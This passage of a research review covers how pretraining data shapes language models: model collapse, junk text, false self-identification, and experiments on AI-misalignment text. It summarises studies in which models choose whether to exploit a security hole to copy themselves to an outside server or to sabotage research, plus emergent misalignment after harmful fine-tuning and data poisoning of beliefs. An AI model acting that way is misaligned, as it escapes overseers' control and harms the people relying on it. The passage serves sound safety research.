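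The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations. They then gave each model safety training, followed by some further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
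| Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | About 8% |

Deletion alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They added the other materials in one fixed order, so we can't tell from the table how well each would work alone. The timing of the tags clearly mattered, since about 30% of the harmful requests succeeded when the researchers used tags only after pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same rewritten and tagged data to study how early in pretraining such material should appear.

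Rewriting can lose facts. One page in Maini and colleagues' data showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and child about a picture "from a long time ago", and the excerpt in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A model trained on it could learn that lynching was terrible, but would learn less about what happened.

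A developer could treat speculation about AI in the same way. Suppose the narrator of a video says that chatbots are sentient and hide it from their makers. A rewritten script could read, "The narrator claims that chatbots are secretly sentient. The video gives no evidence, and researchers disagree about whether such systems could be conscious." This keeps the fact that people make the claim. But the rewriting model sees only the script, so it may report that there is no evidence when the source was in the video's description. Rewriting also adds machine-written text to the corpus, and any bias in how the model discusses AI would spread across all the rewritten pages.

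Tice and colleagues suggest combining the methods. A developer could add examples of well-behaved AIs, rewrite existing discussion of misaligned ones, and delete only especially harmful material.

### Source addresses

Another kind of label needs no judgement about quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests putting each page's domain name before its text. The model learns to predict only the text, not the name. The last 10% of training omits the names so that the model will also work without them.

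A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens in this way, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Users can also put a domain name before a prompt to steer the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's domain name and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's domain name before the prompt made toxic output several times less likely than in ordinary use.

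The names don't need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. The benefit seems to come from marking which pages come from the same site. If that is right, a model could learn that a particular content farm publishes wild claims about AI without anyone labelling the site.

Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full page addresses needed 40% less data to match an ordinary one, but that quality scores and broad topic labels didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that detailed quality scores do help, that coarse ones don't, and that combining detailed scores with addresses gives no further benefit. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds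 that labels improve results on long prompts but not on short ones. A plain "speculative" or "not speculative" label is very coarse, so it probably wouldn't make training faster. It might still be useful for steering the model, since Korbak and colleagues got large effects with only two tags.

None of these experiments labelled speculation about AI. Domain names would also be a poor guide to the quality of video transcripts, because a lecture and a sleep video full of invented history would both have YouTube's domain. A corpus builder would need to record the channel instead.

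## What low-quality and machine-written text does to models' knowledge

Bad training text could make a model less knowledgeable in three ways. A model trained on other models' output may lose rare information, junk text may interfere with learning useful facts, and the model may learn false or outdated claims as if they were true. Different experiments test each of these, and a filter that prevents one may not prevent the others.

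### Losing rare information

Axios reported that researchers who study AI-written articles warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from more and more machine-written text. The feared result is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which models lose rare information, and a late stage, in which their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

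Models trained on machine-written text lose rare facts mainly because of sampling. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, and one of them describes a rare heart condition. A perfect model would learn that 0.1% of sentences are about this condition. If it then writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model trains on a corpus without the condition and can't learn about it. If the condition does appear, there is a similar risk of losing it in every later generation.

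| Mentions in the original 1,000 sentences | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. If this continues long enough, the models produce only one sentence. Real models add further errors because they have limited size and learn imperfectly.

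Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, which produced an artificial corpus as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that corpus and repeated the process. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia articles rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

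The software chose highly likely continuations, which probably removed rare material faster than random sampling would have. The result also depended on discarding the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. In the example above, including 100 original sentences in each new corpus would bring the heart condition back about once in ten generations.

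### Adding new data to old

Old web pages usually stay in the archive when new ones arrive, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they then trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

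When new stories replaced old ones, each generation of models got worse at predicting stories from the original collection. When new stories were added to the old ones, later generations did as well as the first or better. Adding stories also gives later models more text, so the researchers ran a control in which a fully machine-written collection grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the original stories helped.

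The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first generation's error is 1, the total error after n generations behaves like this:

- **New data replace old:** 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n
- **New data replace old, but the amount grows:** 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit but very slowly
- **New data join the old:** at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64

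After 100 generations, the totals would be 100, about 5.2 and at most 1.63.

These results make an outright collapse much less likely, but they don't show that models keep their rare knowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "original" data were machine-written and contained few rare facts. In another experiment, with an image model, error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

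Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit. By that definition, a model that has forgotten some rare diseases hasn't collapsed if its average error has levelled off. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that other researchers measure a loss of variety instead. It also cites an argument that marginalised communities and languages with little online text may suffer earlier and more severely.

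A web crawl also contains a wider mix of text than the training data in these experiments. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly trained models on their own output, while in practice developers unintentionally train on text from many models. One model's text could supply facts that another lacks, although models with similar training data probably have similar gaps.

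If a quality filter keeps a fixed share of pages, high-scoring machine-written pages could partly replace older human ones instead of accumulating alongside them. Visokay and colleagues similarly note that the effect of Common Crawl's changing composition on model collapse depends on how developers weight the text in training.

### Synthetic text that developers add on purpose

The largest experiments use text that researchers generated for training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a language model to rewrite web pages as clear prose or as questions with answers, and to write "textbooks" from web-derived keywords and outlines. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other English sources.

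| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages | Same accuracy of prediction 5 to 10 times sooner, with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text in the training data settled at about 30%, though for textbooks it was often under 5% in the smaller experiments. Using a stronger model to write the text didn't necessarily help, since text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion.

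The difference between rewritten pages and textbooks may matter for content farms. Having a model reword somebody else's article is close to rewriting, since the facts come from an existing page, while generating an article from a search phrase is closer to the textbook method, which gave worse results. But Kang and colleagues chose their prompts to produce good training text, and a content farm has no reason to do that. Their web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting could come from cleaning up pages that a normal filter would have removed.

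Other projects report larger gains from synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Models trained with its rewritten web text scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher on average than models trained with the strongest competing synthetic corpus.

A model can learn a lot from machine-written text when reliable sources supply the facts. *It's All Training* (2026), from Pleias and several universities, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text. The researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. They compared a 600-million-parameter model trained on this text with two others of the same design, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The synthetic-text model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received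 post-training.

The Pleias models scored well below an ordinary web-trained model on tests of broad web knowledge. The researchers attribute this to the limited set of source articles. Repeatedly rewriting the sources can help a model learn what they contain, but it doesn't add the obscure facts they leave out.

### Do newer crawls train worse models?

The experiments above used machine-written text generated for the purpose, so they don't test the text that people publish. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an article about the company's corpus of the same name, describes a more direct check. The researchers trained 192 models, two on each available snapshot of Common Crawl. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 27 billion tokens of data that had undergone basic filtering and deduplication.

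Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and several of the most recent ones did well. To see whether the recent snapshots contained more machine-written text, the researchers counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT uses a lot, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. Snapshots with more of these phrases did not produce worse models.

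Hugging Face concludes only that the synthetic text doesn't seem to have done drastic harm. The phrases are a crude measure, because people use them too and much machine-written text contains none of them. The researchers also couldn't explain why snapshots differed so much, so some other improvement could have hidden a small loss. They caution that larger training runs might give a different result.

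The snapshots also contained little machine-written text. The newest date from early 2024, when the growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply a share of roughly 7%, compared with 24% in August 2026. A test on a current crawl could give a different result even if Hugging Face's was right at the time.

A better test would take one 2026 snapshot and replace the pages that a good detector flags with human-written pages on the same subjects. Researchers could then train identical models on both versions and test them on both rare and common facts. Gains from ordinary quality filters can't settle the question. Nait Saada and colleagues found that these gains may come from selecting text that resembles the benchmarks rather than from removing text that damaged the model's knowledge.

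### Junk and the capacity for facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store. They invented people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained.

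A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date contains log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. With the name and other details, a biography contains about 50 bits. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store about four million of these biographies. When the text stated each fact 100 times, models stored only about 1 bit per parameter.

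The researchers then added junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, which made up seven eighths of the training text. Each of these people appeared less than once on average. The researchers trained the model for eight times as long, so every useful fact still appeared as many times as before.

| Junk in the training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Capacity for useful facts |
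| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |
| Biographies of 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| Biographies of 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

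Junk text that kept introducing new details cut models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Repeating the useful facts more often recovered much of the loss, but a model trained on each fact 1,000 times alongside junk still had less capacity than one trained on each fact 100 times without it. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 biographies did no harm.

Marking the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special marker before every useful biography. They didn't tell the model what the marker meant, but it learned during training that the text after it was worth storing. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. Their result may explain why Gao and colleagues' models learned faster with domain names, even when random strings replaced the names.

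The experiment supports labelling sources, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a real model loses to content farms. The seven-eighths share of junk was not chosen to match a particular corpus. The junk was also extreme, because every detail in it was random and the model couldn't predict any of it from general knowledge. Long lists of product serial numbers on the web come close, and Allen-Zhu and Li use serial numbers as an example.

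Most content-farm articles probably waste less of a model's capacity, because they say familiar things in slightly different words. Ten thousand pages that say AI is changing every part of our lives resemble the repetitive junk, while a channel that invents new medieval cures for every video is closer to the random kind, because the model can't predict the details of each cure. If this comparison holds, a developer who wants to protect a model's capacity should worry more about varied fabrication than about repeated platitudes.

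### Brain Rot

A study of social media posts reports broader damage from junk. For Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot*", the starting material was a million public posts from Twitter, now X, collected in 2023. They defined junk in two separate ways:

- **By engagement:** junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement.
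- **By content:** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out posts with superficial topics or attention-seeking style, such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

The researchers took four post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and trained each one further on junk or comparison posts, then on 5,000 example instructions. In the engagement experiment, each set of posts had about 1.2 million tokens.

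They also varied the share of junk for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows its scores on two tests. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the school science test, and the model reasoned step by step to answer it. RULER tests finding and combining information in long texts.

| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, junk by engagement | RULER, junk by engagement | ARC-Challenge, junk by content | RULER, junk by content |
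| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the extra training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When junk was defined by engagement, the scores fell as the share of junk in the training data rose, although 20% junk made almost no difference. Junk defined by content had very little effect even at 80%, and the scores dropped clearly only when the model trained entirely on junk.

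The scores partly reflect a change in how the model answered. After training on the most engaging posts, 84% of its errors came from failing to reason before answering. The ARC-Challenge score fell by 14.9 points between 0% and 100% junk with step-by-step reasoning, but by only 4.6 points without it. The model may therefore have lost less scientific knowledge than the larger drop suggests.

Xing and colleagues found that the popularity of posts mattered separately from their length. The gap on ARC-Challenge was 16.6 points when they selected posts by popularity alone and 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. Short posts could teach a model to give short answers, but it is unclear why popular posts would harm reasoning.

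The junk also made Llama more likely to follow harmful requests. Its risk score on one test was 61.4 before the extra training, 68.0 after the comparison posts and 88.8 after the engaging ones. Its psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the engaging posts, but also to 39.7 after the comparison posts, so much of the increase came from extra training on tweets of any kind.

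Further training repaired only part of the damage. After training on 50,000 example instructions, the model was still 17.3 points below its baseline on ARC-Challenge. Commercial assistants typically get much more post-training than this, so the result doesn't show that the damage is permanent.

Social media posts are a poor stand-in for content-farm articles, which are long, grammatical and complete. The worst posts in this study had fewer than 30 tokens. FineWeb's rules would probably remove many of the posts but keep the articles. Most of the posts also date from before ChatGPT, so the study doesn't test the effect of machine-written text. Xing and colleagues say it is an open question whether other platforms or kinds of data have similar effects.

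The content-based junk, which includes exaggerated claims and clickbait, is closer to low-quality speculation about AI, and it had the weaker effect. The junk also came at the very end of the models' training, when a small amount of text can change their behavior. In pretraining, similar text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The study therefore supports checking the data in late stages of training more strongly than it supports removing every bad page from a crawl.

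### Learning false claims as facts

Junk text that repeats the same claims wastes less of a model's capacity than junk that doesn't, but it does more harm to accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the model learned almost nothing about the people in the junk data, because each of them appeared less than once on average. It learned facts much better when they appeared 100 times in different words. A model is therefore unlikely to learn an invented claim from a single web page, but it may learn a myth well if hundreds of sites reword it. Deduplication leaves most reworded versions in the corpus.

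Developers use the same effect deliberately. The Pleias researchers generated about 100 variations on each source passage so that their models would remember the facts, and they cite earlier work in which models remembered facts better from rewritten text than from exact repetition. A network of content farms could unintentionally teach a model a false claim in the same way.

Experiments that plant false text in training data provide the clearest evidence that such text causes false beliefs. Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which changing 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to manipulate a model's beliefs, and the effect survived post-training. In a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be nearly 6 billion tokens. That is a lot of text for one false claim, although the study doesn't show that smaller amounts are harmless.

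### What models get wrong about AI

Language models' errors about AI research are easy to document. *ACL-rlg* (2025) tested whether search engines and language models, including GPT-4o, could produce reading lists on topics in computational linguistics, the study of language processing by computers. About a third of the language models' references didn't appear in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. Most of these were probably invented, though the index may lack some real papers.

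The language models also did worse on reading lists from 2023 onwards, while the search engines didn't. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the lack of later text probably explains some of the drop. The researchers also suspect that the models had seen some of the older lists in training, which would have raised their scores on those lists.

Neither result shows that a bad web page caused an error. A model can invent a reference by combining a plausible title with a real researcher's name, even if every reference in its training text was correct. The Pleias researchers worried that a model would learn always to answer if every question in its training corpus had a confident answer. They therefore made 20% of their question-and-answer examples end in a refusal, a correction or an expression of doubt.

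There seems to be no comparable measurement of stale model names or popular myths about how AI works. Stale names could arise if an older model was the newest for longer than its replacement has been. Suppose 1,000 pages a month name the newest model from some company. If model A was the newest for a year and model B replaced it two months before the data ended, the corpus has 12,000 pages that name A and 2,000 that name B. A language model that followed these frequencies would name A 86% of the time. All 14,000 pages could have been accurate when they appeared, so a filter for false or low-quality text would not help. Publication dates might help if the developer kept them with the text.

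The same reasoning applies to wrong dates. A page that says a company will release a model "next spring" is speculation when it appears and may be false a year later. If the release slips, the old prediction and the later report both stay in the crawl. Content farms could make this worse by copying the prediction after it is out of date, but no study has measured how often they do.

The closest evidence on myths comes from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer with a common misconception. The Pleias models matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size, although they lagged behind it on broad web knowledge. Training on Wikipedia-based text may have exposed them to fewer myths. But when the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training examples and left the questions and answers unchanged, the TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points. How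 often a model repeats misconceptions therefore depends on how its training examples present facts as well as on which facts they contain. TruthfulQA covers misconceptions in general, so it can't show what models believe about AI.

Researchers could trace myths about AI to training data by listing common false claims, finding the pages in an open corpus that repeat them, and training one model with those pages and another without. The second model is needed because the first might have made the same mistakes without those pages. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they removed text on biological weapons and measured the drop in knowledge. A model's mistakes about its own name or maker are even harder to trace, since it also learns what to say about itself in post-training.

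Removing bad pages also doesn't supply newer facts. Pleias added 130 documents about its own models, recent events and AI research newer than its copy of Wikipedia. A developer who filters out text about AI would need to add much more, because the filter removes accurate explanations along with the myths.

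## What text about AI does to models' self-description and behaviour

Because a language model is an AI, it may apply a false claim about AI to itself, both in how it describes itself and in how it acts. A false claim about medieval cures can't affect it in this way.

### Models that give the wrong name

Some assistants name the wrong company when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (27%) did this, most often naming OpenAI.

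In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put harder questions to 16 models. Their 12 prompts hide the identity question inside a story, a picture or an unrelated task. They used each prompt in ten separate conversations, and models that can't read pictures got nine prompts. When a model dodged the question, a second model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. A third model then read the whole conversation and judged whether the tested model had directly claimed a false identity.

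| Model | Conversations with a false identity |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast | Near 0% |

Krishna and Jain designed the prompts to cause mistakes, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong name. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can identify itself correctly, because a model that never answered would score zero.

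### Web text or another model's answers

One possible cause is ordinary web text. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers online, some of which begin with the chatbot's name and maker. If most sentences in a corpus that begin "I am an AI assistant made by" end in "OpenAI", a base model will usually end the sentence that way too, whichever company is training it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of the problem, gives a similar explanation for a related mistake, in which a model directs users to another service's documentation, typically when the general training data mention popular services.

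The other possible cause is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often use one model to write example conversations for another, and a few of those examples may contain the first model's name. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, but they tested finished models and had no record of their training data.

The two causes are hard to separate because they can involve the same sentence. If somebody pastes a ChatGPT answer into a forum, the page is both web text and another model's output. A developer might collect that answer by crawling the forum or by asking ChatGPT directly, and the resulting model would make the same mistake. So a wrong name isn't proof that a company copied a competitor. It would be somewhat better evidence if people rarely discussed the named company online, since web text would then be a poor explanation.

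A researcher could train four versions of one model to separate the effect of web pages in which chatbots introduce themselves from the effect of another model's answers. The training data would include both kinds of text for one version, neither for another, and only one kind for each of the remaining two. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

Developers can apparently fix most of the problem, whatever its cause. Between two versions, the rate fell from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training on their own identity, though they couldn't confirm it.

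A developer could also easily filter out sentences in which a chatbot gives its name, but this may only hide the evidence of distillation. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model can pass on its traits through text that never mentions them, even when the text is filtered by meaning. A student model could therefore still pick up some of its teacher's habits after the teacher's name is removed.

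### How a statement about AIs can become behaviour

The name a model is given can affect how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in an invented scenario where an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. The researchers think a different name partly detaches the model from the character it learned in safety training. A model that mistakes itself for another AI might therefore also behave differently.

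The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement during training and later acts on it in a different setting.

1. Several articles report that Heron answers every question in rhyme. None of them quotes an answer.
2. The model learns to predict these articles, and so learns to connect Heron with rhyme.
3. Later, somebody tells the model that it is Heron and asks for a train time.
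4. The most likely continuation is now a rhyming answer, although nothing in the conversation mentions rhyme.

"You are an AI assistant" works in the same way, except that the relevant articles are everything in the corpus about AIs. Tice and colleagues use the term alignment prior for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. A simple way to write this is

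P(bad act | "You are an AI") = Σ P(c | "You are an AI") × P(bad act | c)

where c runs over the kinds of character the model has learned. Suppose the prompt puts 20% of the weight on a film villain that behaves badly 90% of the time, and 80% on a polite helper that does so 5% of the time. The total is 0.18 + 0.04, or 22%. Halving the villain's share brings it down to 13.5%. A developer could do that by removing stories about villains or by adding more about helpers.

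The formula also shows why removing all text about AI has an uncertain effect. The model still has to predict what "an AI" would do, so the weight shifts to other characters, perhaps a loyal employee or a cunning servant.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, set out the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment in a March 2025 essay. In a related argument the same year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote that developers had asked base models to play an AI assistant that didn't yet exist, so the models had to fill in its personality from whatever text they had learned from, including science fiction. Filtering addresses harmful text, which Turner considers the main problem, but not the lack of a good description of the assistant, which nostalgebraist emphasizes more.

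### Training models with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues based their experiment partly on these two essays. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM's corpus and midtrained on another 50 billion. One model trained on unfiltered text, and another on text from which their blocklist had removed most mentions of AI. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in one set of documents gave in to temptation, while those in the other faced similar temptations and behaved well. The documents included research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film summaries.

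To test the models, the researchers had Claude write 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the AI finds a security hole that would let it copy itself to an outside server, and it can either use the hole or report it. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for these, so they could use them to test whether an effect carries over to new situations. Every question appeared in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

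| Text used to train the base model | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus AIs behaving well | 4% | 4% |

Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Good examples reduced them by more than twice as much on the article questions, without removing anything. The documents about bad behaviour had a surprisingly weak effect, raising the rate of bad choices by 6 points on the scenarios they described and not at all on the textbook questions.

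The timing of the synthetic documents mattered more than their quantity. When the researchers added the bad examples only in midtraining, the rate of bad choices rose to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. They also tried a short extra stage after midtraining, with a billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Bad examples in that stage raised the rates to 74% and 68%, and good examples lowered both to about 1%, even though the stage had roughly a tenth of the synthetic tokens used to train models on such documents throughout. A bad document in the last part of training may therefore affect a model much more than the same document in the original crawl.

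Among the good examples, stories with friendly AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about AIs facing serious temptations. The researchers suggest that most of a story's words go on plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a river trip to a situation involving a security vulnerability.

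### What remains after post-training

Developers don't release assistants straight after midtraining, so Tice and colleagues gave each model the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests and included little about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The table shows results on the article questions under each of two opening instructions.

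| Text used before post-training | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly in midtraining only | 47% | 42% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well throughout | 12% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus AIs behaving well throughout | 11% | 7% |

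The advantage from filtering shrank to between 6 and 10 points. In the third row, a model that had seen millions of extra documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the filtered one, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to target. Adding the same kind of documents only in midtraining had the opposite effect, so timing seems to matter here as well.

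Filtering adds very little once a model has good examples. After post-training, it lowered the rate by about 2 percentage points with either instruction. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 16% against 13%. The researchers conclude that such a small gain doesn't justify the work of filtering a whole corpus and the risk of losing useful text.

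They also tested some public models for comparison. OLMo 2, an older 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, made bad choices 13% of the time with the first instruction and 8% with the second. Olmo 3 scored 14% and 13%. These figures are close to those of the model with good examples, yet there is no sign that either public model had AI text removed from its training data or special documents added. Both had much more training than the experimental models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change to the training data. But it suggests that a developer can reach a low score by other means, and that 41% is not typical of models trained on unfiltered text.

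### Problems with the 45% and the 31%

A model guessing at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45% shows almost no preference either way. The figure doesn't mean that an assistant would copy itself to an outside server in nearly half of real cases. The filtered model preferred the good answer more clearly, and that difference still needs explaining.

Part of the explanation could be a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first. Because each question appears in both orders, a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. If a model answers a share b of questions by position, and makes the bad choice at a rate m on the rest, its score is

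b × 50% + (1 − b) × m

Tice and colleagues report that their unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose answers by position. If its true rate were 31%, like the filtered model's, but it picked the first answer on a fifth of the questions regardless of content, it would pick the first answer about 60% of the time overall and score 35%. With most of the prompts, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time, so position probably explains only about 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

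The researchers also pretrained the filtered model themselves but, to save money, took the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues' earlier project and gave it their own midtraining. They followed the earlier project's settings closely, but the training could still have differed slightly.

Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their margins of error of about one or two points measure how much the score changes with the wording of the prompt. Two models trained on the same data in a different order might differ by more than that. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable from run to run, and a gap of 14 points is probably not due to chance, though a gap of 2 points easily could be.

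For someone who wants to filter out cheap speculation, the biggest difficulty is that the blocklist took out research papers along with stories about murderous robots. The improvement could have come from losing the stories, the papers or both. There was also no control in which the researchers removed a random 9% of the corpus and repeated other text to fill the gap. A more informative experiment would compare at least four filters, which would remove

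- unsupported claims about AI,
- hostile portrayals of AI, however well written,
- all text about AI, and
- the same amount of text at random.

We can also learn very little from the experiment about low-quality or machine-written text, because it varied whether text was about AI. DCLM's pages predate ChatGPT, so hardly any of the text that Tice and colleagues removed can have been machine-written. The pages had also passed a quality filter, which would already have removed much of the worst human writing.

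On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model gave more answers associated with manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this happened because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. Post-training removed most of these differences.

### Do the effects come back?

If post-training only covered up what a model had learned from its corpus, the bad behaviour might return when somebody trained the model further. A December 2025 draft of the study reported that after some harmless fine-tuning, the unfiltered model moved back towards its earlier rate of bad choices, while the filtered model did not. That would have been a strong argument for filtering, because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

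The result didn't hold up when Tice and colleagues used more fine-tuning data for the February 2026 paper. After fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, all the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training.

A better corpus also did not protect models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and this happened to every model. For example, the model trained throughout on text showing AIs behaving well recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

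### OpenAI's test on a larger model

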